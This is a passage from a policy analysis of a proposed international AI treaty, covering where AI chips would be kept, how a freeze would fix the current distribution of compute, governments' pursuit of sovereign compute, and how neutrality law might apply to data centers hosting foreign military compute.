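Outsiders could disable the chips without the operator's help only by using hardware locks or attacking the facility. Article VII allows for remote deactivation, but Scher and colleagues think that secure on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years to develop and that retrofitting existing chips might take another year or two. An attack would mean striking the territory of a state that may have nuclear weapons. A shutdown would also stop AI systems that, as Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms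 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, may be creating a lot of economic value or supporting critical services. Other governments would therefore hesitate to demand a shutdown on mere suspicion, and the custodian would know that.

Consolidation also makes it easier for a state to seize its own companies' chips, because most of them would be in a few known buildings, with their serial numbers already on record.

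The commentary on the draft's withdrawal clause mentions stronger safeguards that the draft does not require. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters, or chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep running. States could also move key infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate it if the owner withdrew.

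### Seizure and war

Only chips kept abroad are at risk of seizure by a host, and Article V may make it harder to move them out of the host's reach. If relations with Norway worsened, the Japanese company could not ship its chips out without 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval, unless the move qualified as an emergency. If Norway withdrew from the treaty, it would have to surrender or disable the Japanese chips along with its own. Article V gives the owner no claim to compensation in either case.

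In a war, national custody at least makes it clear who is responsible. The army that guards the country also guards the data center, and the government can disable or evacuate the chips in an emergency. But the inspectors would probably leave, so other states would lose sight of the cluster just when its government had most reason to misuse it. Inspectors could also do little if an invader captured the site. At Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, international inspectors arrived in September 2022, six months after Russian troops had captured it. They could report on the plant's condition but not return it to Ukraine.

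### Owners, courts and elections

Companies own most frontier chips, so a government that signed the treaty would still need domestic authority over those chips. For the United States, Scher and colleagues suggest using the Fifth Amendment, under which the government may take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. They also suggest voluntary programs in which a government buys chips or subsidizes electricity for owners who move them into monitored buildings. Based on the counts given earlier, buying every AI chip in the United States would cost about $400 billion at 2025 prices.

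It is less clear what Washington would owe owners who kept their chips but could no longer use them for some purposes. Taking physical possession of chips would probably require payment, since the Supreme Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that the duty to compensate covers movable goods as well as land. Whether inspections would require payment is less certain. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court found that California had taken property by giving union organizers a right to enter farms, but it distinguished that right from ordinary health and safety inspections. A ban on large training runs would leave owners with data centers that could still run existing models. American courts seldom award compensation for such partial losses, though a company whose business was training frontier models would very likely sue anyway.

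Disputes about money need not delay consolidation, because the US government can often take property first and pay later, but a lack of legal authority would. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from running steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized the seizure. Congress would probably have to authorize consolidation before the 120 days began. Chinese companies have much less chance of defeating their central government in court, so China could probably consolidate and commandeer its chips faster than the United States could.

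Domestic law can also allow a government to bar inspectors. The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Under a similar clause in an AI statute, a president could keep inspectors out of a data center without breaking American law, even if doing so broke the AI treaty.

A treaty also has to survive changes of government. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, and twenty years would cover five American presidential terms. The United States left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, and abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran three years after signing it, following one change of president. Under national custody, a new president who opposed the AI agreement would command the guards from the first day in office.

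## How national custody would fix today's distribution of chips

National custody leaves the chips where they are, so an agreement built on it would start with about three-quarters of the world's AI compute in the United States. Whether that share lasts depends on the rule for installing new chips. If every new chip needs approval, and approvals are given in proportion to existing holdings, each state keeps the share it had on the day of signing.

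The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not quite freeze today's distribution of chips. Article VI presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members, so a rich latecomer could still buy more. But the Executive Council may cap world production at a level that allows "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion", and the article has no rule for who would get the capped output. American companies could outbid most other buyers and would probably keep most of it. The draft has stricter rules for chipmaking machines. Selling them to another member requires the consent of both the United States and China, so a country that makes no AI chips today might never start.

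### The arithmetic of a freeze

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, 75 in one state and 25 everywhere else. If the leading state is not allowed to add any, its share falls to half only when the others have tripled theirs from 25 to 75. By Stanford HAI's count of the world's compute, they would need about 8.6 million more H100-equivalents, which would cost about $270 billion at 2025 prices. This would take them eleven and a half years at 10 percent annual growth and more than twenty-two years at 5 percent.

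The result depends heavily on the rule for new chips. The table starts from the same 75 and 25 units and shows the distribution after five years, the assumed lifetime of a chip.

| Rule for new chips | Leading state | Everyone else | Leading state's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side replaces its own worn-out chips | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| Both sides grow by 10 percent a year | 121 | 40 | 75% |
| Only the others grow, by 10 units a year in total | 75 | 75 | 50% |
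| The world total stays at 100 and the two sides split the replacements equally | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| The leading state replaces its own chips and the others get none | 75 | 0 | 100% |

Equal percentage growth widens the gap from 50 units to about 80 and gives nothing to a country that starts with no chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues name Australia, Italy and South Korea among the American allies with no major publicly known AI chip cluster in operation.

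The last two rows matter most, because chips wear out. After about five years the original chips are gone, and the distribution depends on who received the replacements. A treaty could therefore reduce the leader's share to half without scrapping a working chip or adding to the world's total. A leader that controlled the supply could also use the replacement rule to increase its share. The 100 percent in the table is unrealistic, since China makes some of its own chips, but if the others could replace only half of what wore out, the leader would still reach 86 percent.

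Negotiators would also have to choose whether to match replacements to old chips by number or by computing capacity. If the others' 25 units consisted of 50 old chips running at half speed, replacing each with a new chip would double their capacity and raise their share to 40 percent, while replacing only the same capacity would leave their share at 25 percent.

The effect of a freeze also depends on its starting date. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, forecasters expected Malaysia's data center capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. A freeze at the 2023 level would have prevented nearly all of that capacity from being built. A government that expected a freeze would build as fast as it could before signing. Negotiators could prevent this by choosing a past date, but that would penalize countries that had only just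 begun building.

### Whether a freeze concentrates power

The main argument against a freeze is that it would stop anyone from lawfully catching up with the leader and give the leader a say over everyone else's supply. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China can each veto the Technical Body's decisions, including its approval of chip transfers. Either could apparently hold up a shipment to Brazil, which would have no equivalent power over them.

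The leader would also be best placed for a breakout. At half speed, all the compute in the United States could perform 10^28 operations, ten thousand times the draft's ceiling, in about 18 days. The rest of the world together would need 54 days, and China alone about 90. Real times would be longer, because no government could easily run every chip on its territory as one machine, but the ratios show how hard it would be to overtake the leader once a breakout had started.

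Redistributing chips so that the leader held 50 of the 100 units instead of 75 would lengthen its 18 days to 27, giving the others only nine more days to stop it. The others would also need 27 days, so they could respond in kind. Redistribution would also put large clusters in the hands of more governments. Someone who mainly fears domination by one state would see that as a benefit, but Scher and colleagues would see it as a drawback because they fear superintelligence whoever builds it.

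One argument for a freeze is that it takes the most from the leader in absolute terms. If everyone would otherwise have grown by 10 percent, the leader, with 75 units, gives up 7.5 in the first year, and all the others, with 25 between them, give up 2.5. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. A hardware lead would also matter less than it does now, because everyone would face the same ceiling on training. Extra chips could lawfully be used to serve more users but not to train a more capable model. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their proposal.

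This defense is partly right, but it assumes that the leader would have won the race without a freeze. Malaysia's compute capacity was growing faster than that of the United States, though from a tiny base, so Malaysia would lose proportionally more from a freeze.

Rivals have accepted unequal freezes before. The SALT I agreement of 1972 left the Soviet Union with 1,618 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States with 1,054. Washington could accept that because it was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile, and because the agreement would last only five years. Congress still asked the president to seek equal numbers in any later treaty. An unequal halt on AI that might last decades would be much harder to accept.

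### When remote access is a substitute

A country without chips can rent time on someone else's, which spreads the use of compute without moving any hardware. For most commercial work, renting is a real substitute for owning chips. A signal can cross 5,000 kilometers of optical fiber and return in 50 milliseconds, a delay that someone waiting for a translation will not notice. The MIRI draft would let non-members rent computing time in member states, though Scher and colleagues mention banning such rentals as an option.

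Renting does not change who has custody. If the others rented 25 of the leader's 75 units, each side could use 50, but the leader would still guard all 75.

The leader could also take the rented units back. Its government can order the provider to stop serving a customer, which the November BIS rule now makes possible for many Chinese customers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a provider may raise its prices or move scarce capacity to other clients, and that a customer cannot stockpile AI capabilities in preparation. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended the accounts of Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union, but not India, imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the service within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

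War can interrupt access to compute even when no one decides to withdraw it. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) reports that strikes on data centers in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighboring states that had no part in the fighting.

Remote access is therefore a good substitute for customers who could wait a few weeks or switch to a provider under another government, but a poor one for an army or for a government in a dispute with the provider's government. A small reserve would help, and the draft lets anyone keep sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities. Together these have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a freely downloadable model with several hundred billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They could keep a ministry running but would be too few to support a national economy.

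### The AI Diffusion rule

The United States tried to set the distribution of advanced chips by regulation in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The AI Diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Everyone else, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen, was in a middle tier that could buy them only up to a cap.

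CSIS puts the ceiling at 49,901 H100-equivalents for each country through 2027, about 0.3 percent of the world total by Stanford HAI's count. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government could double its ceiling by aligning its export controls, energy policy and technology security with Washington's. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward the ceiling. Approved companies based in middle-tier countries could apply for their own allocations, rising to 320,000.

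American companies with the rule's general authorization to build abroad also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and three-quarters in the top tier, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. To install 100,000 chips in Malaysia, such a company would have needed about 1.4 million worldwide, over 700,000 of them at home. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains that these ratios roughly matched where the chips already were. The Biden administration wanted the ratios to steer new construction, and the White House summary mentions "keeping frontier training at home".

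The rule thus set minimum shares for American companies, whose totals could grow without limit, but fixed quantities for middle-tier countries. Those quantities would have become a smaller share of total capacity every year as everyone else's capacity grew. CSIS calculates that the ceiling of about 50,000 H100s was equivalent to some 22,000 of Nvidia's next chip, the B200, or 13,000 of the one after that.

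According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips belonging to approved companies were exempt from the host country's ceiling. The easiest way for a middle-tier country to get more compute was therefore to let an American cloud company build and own it.

Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. The European Commission protested on the day the rule was published. It said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy chips without limits. Poland, a NATO ally in the middle tier, also objected, and China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures. CSIS expected middle-tier governments to comply in public while looking for other suppliers, and perhaps to pool their allocations. It also thought the Gulf states might welcome the rule, since they had previously needed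 a license for any purchase and would now know their limit.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it, so nobody found out how the rule would have worked. The department told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. One of the department's complaints was that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status.

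Washington has since turned to promoting exports. In April 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce invited groups of companies to offer complete packages of American AI technology to foreign partners (*Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports*, 2026). CyberScoop reports that officials will choose among the packages by their own view of the "national interest", without fixed scoring. No published rule limits how much foreign buyers can purchase under the program or entitles them to any supply.

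### Quotas, guarantees and the nuclear bargain

A treaty could set quotas openly instead of inheriting them from today's distribution, but agreeing on a formula would be difficult. Allocating chips by population would cut the American share from about 75 percent to 4 percent, and allocating them by economic output would cut it to about a quarter. No American government would sign either if it applied to existing chips. A quota for new chips alone, like the equal split of replacements in the table, would probably be easier to negotiate, though it would still leave some American data centers partly empty.

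Quotas that openly rank states also cause resentment. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. It held for more than a decade, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed two years later.

An access guarantee would leave the chips where they are and promise other states either the use of some of them or a supply of new ones. Several proposals offer chips as a reward for joining an international regime. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) would let a state import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would have members restrict sales of high-end hardware to outsiders and would offer members technical support. But permission to buy is weaker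 than a guarantee, because the supplier may still refuse to sell.

The nuclear industry has a partial answer to this. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has owned a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough for roughly one full load of a large power reactor. A member that complies with inspections can buy from the reserve if its normal supply breaks down. A reserve of chips would be harder to run, because uranium keeps for decades and chips become obsolete in a few years. The agency would have to keep buying new chips, and either leave them idle or rent them to customers it could remove in an emergency. It would also have to house them somewhere, which raises the problems of pooled international sites.

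Proposals for an AI treaty most often borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The NPT used a cutoff date to fix which countries could have nuclear weapons, recognizing as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. All other members promise never to acquire such weapons and accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to share it, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

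The NPT has 191 parties, and most people credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states low. But India, which called the treaty discriminatory, never joined, and neither did Israel or Pakistan. The five nuclear states that the treaty recognises still have their weapons more than half a century later. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, largely out of frustration with those five. Stauffacher writes that people in the Global South widely see Article IV's promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology as under-delivered. He thinks most states would reject binding limits on AI if the countries that already had the technology seemed to be "pulling up the ladder", and that any offer of access would need funding from the start.

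The MIRI draft is fairer than the NPT in one respect, since it would forbid superintelligence to everyone, including the United States and China. But access to chips would be unequal, and chips have far more civilian uses than warheads. A closer nuclear parallel is uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs. Iran has long claimed that Article IV of the NPT gives it a right to enrich, which the United States has long denied. Under an AI treaty, there would be the same dispute over large clusters unless the treaty specified what latecomers were entitled to. The MIRI draft's preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, and its Article VI presumes approval of chip sales, but neither requires anyone to sell.

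## Why states want their compute at home

Many governments are paying to build compute at home rather than renting it or keeping their own chips in a country with spare power. They usually call the goal sovereign AI. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines this as the ability to govern strategically important AI systems under national law and in the public interest, with enough practical control over data, computing power, models and safety measures. "Enough" can mean anything from self-sufficiency to careful reliance on foreign suppliers, so governments that promise sovereign AI can want quite different things.

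### Four aims under one name

A government that wants its compute at home may want the chips on its own soil, a domestic company running them, no foreign law applying to them, and assurance that no outsider can cut off its access.

Having the chips on national soil does not free a state from foreign jurisdiction over them. In December 2024 Canada promised C$2 billion over five years for sovereign compute. The first award, C$240 million, went to the Toronto AI company Cohere for capacity at a new data center in Ontario that the American company CoreWeave runs. Canadian police can enter the building, but CoreWeave is subject to American courts and export rules.

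| Arrangement | Chips at home | National operator | Only national law | Safe from a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian site run by an American company | Yes | No | No | No |
| European site run by a European company, with Nvidia chips | Yes | Yes | No, US export law follows the chips | For the chips already installed, mostly |
| Chinese state site with Huawei chips | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Nearly, though Chinese chipmakers still need some foreign equipment |
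| Downloaded open model on servers rented in several countries | No | No | No | Partly, since the user can move it |

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) separates legal sovereignty, which means jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to see what the machines are doing and keep them running. In the Norwegian example, Norway would have only legal sovereignty as long as the French engineers held the passwords.

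Stauffacher thinks national control of infrastructure is mostly about resilience and is compatible with international coordination, but that the ambition to train frontier models at home makes a country less willing to accept outside safety limits. A treaty that capped training would still let a government run hospital software on domestic chips.

### What governments are buying

The European Union's "AI gigafactories" are the main attempt by a group of states to buy sovereign compute together. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven, offering up to €10 billion of EU and national money in the hope of attracting €20 billion more from private investors, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), from the EU's supercomputing body, requires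 each site to have three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful European AI facility. If that facility is JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, a gigafactory would have 72,000 to 96,000, nearly as many as the imaginary cluster in Norway. Seven would have about 580,000 chips, or roughly 3 percent of the world's compute on Stanford HAI's figures if each is counted as an H100, though newer chips would be faster.

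Much of the money is uncertain. The EU's half would be €5 billion, but its payments for the first phase total only €1 billion, and the rest depends on a 2028 to 2034 budget that governments have not yet agreed, according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. National governments must match the EU's contribution, and 18 of the 27 have pledged about €3 billion in total, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, which relays a Politico report. The Dutch government wrote in March that it had no room in its budget.

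Nobody had submitted a bid for the EU's gigafactories by October 22, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). The deadline for the larger sites has since moved from November 12 to December 30, and Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos have reportedly left one of the German consortia, according to Presse Augsburg's *Bericht*.

The EU wants European operators but has accepted American chips. EuroHPC JU may exclude companies from outside the participating states if their involvement would harm the Union's interests or security. KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI industry association, wants it to go further and reject any consortium dominated by a large non-European cloud provider. But the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware, so the gigafactories would depend on American export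 policy whenever they needed new chips.

India subsidizes computing time instead of building its own sites. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with about 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) over five years, pays part of the cost of renting GPUs from private companies in India. By late 2025 it had signed up about 38,000 GPUs. *Sovereign AI* (2025) warns that India may be paying for sovereign inputs, such as public compute and homegrown models, without getting sovereign outcomes. But India has a reason to distrust suppliers, because in the late 1980s the US government refused to sell it the most powerful Cray supercomputers. India set up its own supercomputing center in response.

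South Korea cares a lot about who trains the models. Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply the country with more than 260,000 GPUs, about 50,000 of them for the government and the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the internet company Naver. The government also runs a contest to develop a national model. In January 2026 it dropped Naver's entry, partly because Naver had reused trained parameters from a Chinese model, but it did not object to the American hardware.

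France has invited foreign ownership of data centers but handles military work separately. In February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment, including a one-gigawatt data center for the United Arab Emirates. The defense ministry has hired the French company Mistral and keeps its intelligence on French servers, according to Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*.

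China comes closest to pursuing all four aims at once. The third round of its state chip fund raised 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in May 2024. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove installed foreign chips from sites less than 30 percent complete. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Chinese leaders could fully understand the dangers of AI and still prefer a weaker domestic industry to a stronger one that exposes their research to foreigners. Removing working Nvidia chips when Huawei makes only a few percent as many chips as Nvidia is fairly good evidence for this.

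### The owner's argument against hosting abroad

A government deciding whether to put its chips in another country, or in an enclave shared with others, has four reasons to refuse. Depending on others exposes it to coercion, a host or partner can learn its secrets, its army and intelligence agencies cannot share their computers, and prestige and industry go to the country where the facilities are built. These claims are not equally strong, and some of the best evidence for them concerns suppliers of services rather than host states.

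### Coercion

Governments do cut off other countries' access to digital services, sometimes to win concessions. The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025, and the satellite company Maxar cut Ukrainian users' access to imagery they received through an American government program. Washington resumed sharing intelligence once Kyiv accepted its ceasefire proposal. In May 2025 Washington told the leading suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China, then lifted the ban in July as part of a trade deal.

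The largest cut-off of an AI service had a different motive. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order did not require a general shutdown (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026), but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Willison (2026), a programmer testing the connection with a script, lost access at 9:59 that evening, Eastern time.

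The government was worried about a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the method exposed only minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The episode is strong evidence that allies can lose a service overnight because of a dispute in which they have no part, though it is weak evidence of coercion because no foreign government had to make a concession to get the models back.

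Chips on national soil would not have helped a customer in June, because Anthropic controlled the models. They also would not have helped Nayara Energy, the Indian refiner that lost access to its Microsoft accounts in 2025. Protection from such cut-offs requires a domestic operator and a model that the user can run without its developer's permission. A ministry with sixteen H100s and a downloaded model would be safer from a cut-off than one that relied on a large local data center run by an American cloud company.

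Conversely, an owner that put its own chips, staff and models in a foreign country would mainly need to worry about the host. There are few precedents for a host government taking over someone else's compute, partly because governments have rarely placed their own frontier clusters abroad. The Dutch intervention at Nexperia shows that even a rich country with independent courts will take control of a foreign company's decisions when it thinks its security is at stake. So the premise is sound, though there is more evidence about suppliers than about hosts.

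### Secrets

Whoever controls a building has a good chance of learning what happens inside it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a drive smaller than a finger. Modern servers can keep data encrypted while they work on it, so even the building's operator should be unable to read it. But in October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that a device costing less than $1,000, inserted between the processor and memory of current Intel and AMD servers, could extract keys this protection depends on. The attack needs physical access, which a host's technicians could easily get unless the owner guarded the machines.

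A state's data can be exposed even when it is held in a neutral country or at home. For decades the CIA, jointly with German intelligence until the 1990s, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. The agencies read many of the messages. China paid for and built the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia, and *Le Monde* reported in 2018 that computers there had been sending data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it.

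Spying is therefore a risk everywhere, but a host has more time and better access than a visiting inspector. This is probably the strongest of the four premises for a laboratory whose trained models are worth more than its chips. It matters much less for a cluster that serves ordinary customers with a model anyone can download.

### Military and intelligence work

States sometimes put intelligence work on foreign machines. *The Guardian* reported in August 2025 that Israeli military intelligence had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft investigated and in September disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Other agencies will have learned that publicity can lead a foreign company to cut off services they rely on.

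A state has reason to keep compute at home for work that it would have to hide from a host country or might need in a war the host opposed. A hosting agreement that exempted such work would be easier for governments to sign. But each state would then keep at home the clusters its rivals most wanted moved, and could run forbidden training on them.

### Prestige and industry

Politicians act as though hosting AI compute facilities brings prestige. The Commission expected four or five expressions of interest in the gigafactories and received 77, covering 60 locations, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Five weeks before a general election, Spain's digital minister promised that his country would host one of the first. Expressing interest cost nothing at that stage, and enthusiasm fell when bidders had to find the money.

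There is less evidence that hosting compute attracts industry. The World Economic Forum's *AI geopolitics and data centres in the age of technological rivalry* says that a major data center can attract cloud companies and AI research, but doesn't measure the effect. Just Security predicts that most host countries will supply land and electricity while foreign companies keep the chips, the models and the valuable intellectual property. Fakti reports that few European companies want to rent compute to train their own models, although the gigafactories must reserve half their capacity for this purpose. A start-up in Lisbon can use machines in Finland about as easily as machines in Porto. It needs an affordable price and guaranteed access, and a hosting treaty could provide both.

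### Power, money and time

The pressure against keeping compute at home comes mostly from electricity. The International Energy Agency projects that data centers' consumption will rise from 415 terawatt-hours a year to 945 by 2030. Data centers used 22 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. Singapore paused approvals of new data centers from 2019 to 2022. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that a country's power and cooling physically limit its sovereignty, regardless of its laws. Data is much easier to move than electricity, which favors putting the chips where the power is.

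Cost is the other obstacle. The $3 billion of chips in the Norwegian example would cost about 7 percent of Estonia's annual output, and Estonia would have to replace them within a few years. Building is also slow. Ursula von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025, but the first would not open until the second half of 2028 if the winners sign in early 2027 and take the full 18 months allowed.

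Pooling helps small states with all of this, and the EU is already doing it. Estonia and 17 other countries have signed the joint purchasing agreement, although there will be only about seven sites. According to EuroHPC JU, a government that pledges money but does not get a site pays nothing toward construction and may still buy computing time. Stauffacher recommends similar regional facilities for poorer countries, none of which could pay for a frontier training run alone. EU members can accept chips on a neighbor's soil partly because the same court in Luxembourg can rule against any of them, and few other regions have a comparable court.

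### Who might agree, and on what terms

States that would otherwise rent from an American company have the least to lose from putting their compute abroad. Small European countries, Singapore and the many countries with no AI compute would probably accept a foreign site if it came with rights they could enforce, because they would gain more control than they have now. The Emirates have already agreed to keep compute in France. France and India might send some commercial work abroad but would almost certainly refuse to move military systems.

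China would refuse to move its compute abroad, judging by what it has done to its own data centers. The United States would also refuse to move most of its frontier compute. American companies do build abroad in search of power, but they own the sites and Washington sets the export conditions. Washington objects to another government having custody.

Several terms could persuade the governments in between to keep chips abroad. An owner could divide its chips equally among three hosts, so that it would lose only a third of them in one seizure, and keep a reserve at home large enough to run essential services. Its own staff could guard the server hall and hold the encryption keys. The host could deposit the value of the chips with a third party and forfeit the deposit if it seized them. For the Norwegian cluster, the deposit would be $3 billion, which a host would tie up only in return for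 a large fee or a share of the computing time.

A host's promises would still not bind the company that supplies the chips or models, or that company's government. The United States would have to promise not to use export controls against declared facilities that obey the treaty. It would give up a power it used in June 2026 and extended in November, so it would probably want something substantial in return, such as inspectors inside Chinese data centers.

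## Hosting by a neutral state

A government that agreed to keep some of its chips abroad would want a host with no stake in its disputes. Many states describe themselves as neutral in this sense, but the term has a narrower legal meaning, and the duties that go with it could oblige a host to shut down compute it had promised to protect.

### What neutrality requires

In law, a neutral state is one that takes no part in an armed conflict between other states (Tang 2026). Most of the rules on neutrality come from treaties that governments signed at The Hague in 1907. *Hague Convention (V) Respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907), which covers war on land, makes neutral territory inviolable and bars belligerents (the warring states) from moving troops or munitions across it. Article 3 forbids them to build a radio station there to communicate with their forces, or to use one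 that they built there before the war for purely military purposes and never opened to public messages. Article 5 requires the neutral state to prevent these acts on its territory. A companion convention on naval war forbids neutral governments to supply either side with warships, ammunition or other war material.

The rules on private business are looser. A neutral state need not stop companies from selling arms to a belligerent (Article 7) or stop belligerents from using state-owned or private telegraph and telephone cables (Article 8). If it restricts either, it must apply the same restriction to both sides (Article 9).

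Any state that stays out of a war has these duties while the war lasts, but Switzerland is permanently neutral. According to swissfederalism.ch's *Federal Council adopts report on neutrality*, it pledged in 1815 to take no part in armed conflicts, and in exchange the powers that had defeated Napoleon recognized its territory as inviolable. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (2021) adds that a permanently neutral state must, even in peacetime, accept no military obligations and do nothing that would make neutrality impossible if war came. A peacetime promise to house a foreign army's computers might break that rule.

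A non-aligned state such as Malaysia has only decided not to join a bloc, and it can legally reverse that decision. Norway, the host in the running example, could be a neutral host in a dispute between Brazil and India, but not in one between the United States and China, because it belongs to NATO.

### Whether a host of military compute can stay neutral

The 1907 Hague rules on neutrality predate computers, so how they apply to a data center depends on whether it is more like a public cable or a military radio station.

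Suppose Japan goes to war, Norway stays out, and the Japanese army rents time from the French operator on the Norwegian cluster, which also serves hospitals and banks. By analogy with Articles 7 and 8, Norway could let this continue as long as Japan's enemy could rent time on the same terms. According to CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Estonia, France similarly holds that sending data through a neutral country does not violate that country's neutrality if the transmission has no effects there. These comparisons are weaker for a cluster that helps an army choose targets, because it does more than carry messages.

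If the Japanese army has a hall of its own, closed to other customers, the hall looks much more like the radio station in Article 3. The Swiss government holds in *Switzerland's position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 2021) that belligerents may not conduct cyber operations from installations on a neutral state's territory. *The U.S.-Iran War* (Kudrin, 2026) applies Article 3 to permanent American bases in the Gulf. On this reading, a host that agreed to a base in peacetime still violates neutrality if it lets the base support attacks in wartime. Article 3 mentions only communications equipment, so Kudrin is stretching it, and applying it to data centers stretches it further. Both readings fit its purpose, which is to keep neutral territory from serving one side's operations.

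A host could probably stay neutral while private data centers sold computing time to any buyer, but probably not if it let a belligerent's forces use a cluster reserved for them. Few governments have taken a position. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* compares the published views of 23 states on international law in cyberspace and finds that only six clearly apply neutrality law to it.

A neutral government may not know that the problem exists. Swissinfo's *Google's business dealings with Israel* reports that Swiss authorities examined cloud services that Google partly develops in Zurich and supplies to Israel under a $1.2 billion contract shared with Amazon. They found no breach of the laws on arms control or private security services. Cloud services need no license in Switzerland, and the economic affairs office conceded that controls lag behind the military use of such tools. One member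 of parliament has proposed stricter rules, while another fears that they would drive technology companies away.

A host that fails to prevent military use may come under attack. Kudrin cites a manual on air and missile warfare that allows a belligerent to use necessary force to end a serious violation of neutrality when it has no timely alternative. How far this right survives the UN Charter's ban on force is disputed. A data center is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* argues that running or updating military AI there would meet this test, but having trained a model there before the war would not. In the American and Israeli view, an attacker need not weigh the loss of civilian servers in the same building. *Clouds of war* (2026), from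 the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that belligerents may feel compelled to strike such sites far from the fighting.

If the host does prevent military use, an owner that goes to war could lose its chips there because the host is obeying the law. When the United States was neutral in 1914, it banned coded radio messages, and its navy took over two German-owned radio stations. Switzerland cut so many telephone lines that its international calls fell by more than 99 percent between 1913 and 1915. The American ban was formally impartial, but it favored Britain, which still had a secure diplomatic channel by cable. Similarly, an equal ban on military use of compute would do more harm to whichever side had put more of its compute in the neutral country.

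### The data embassy

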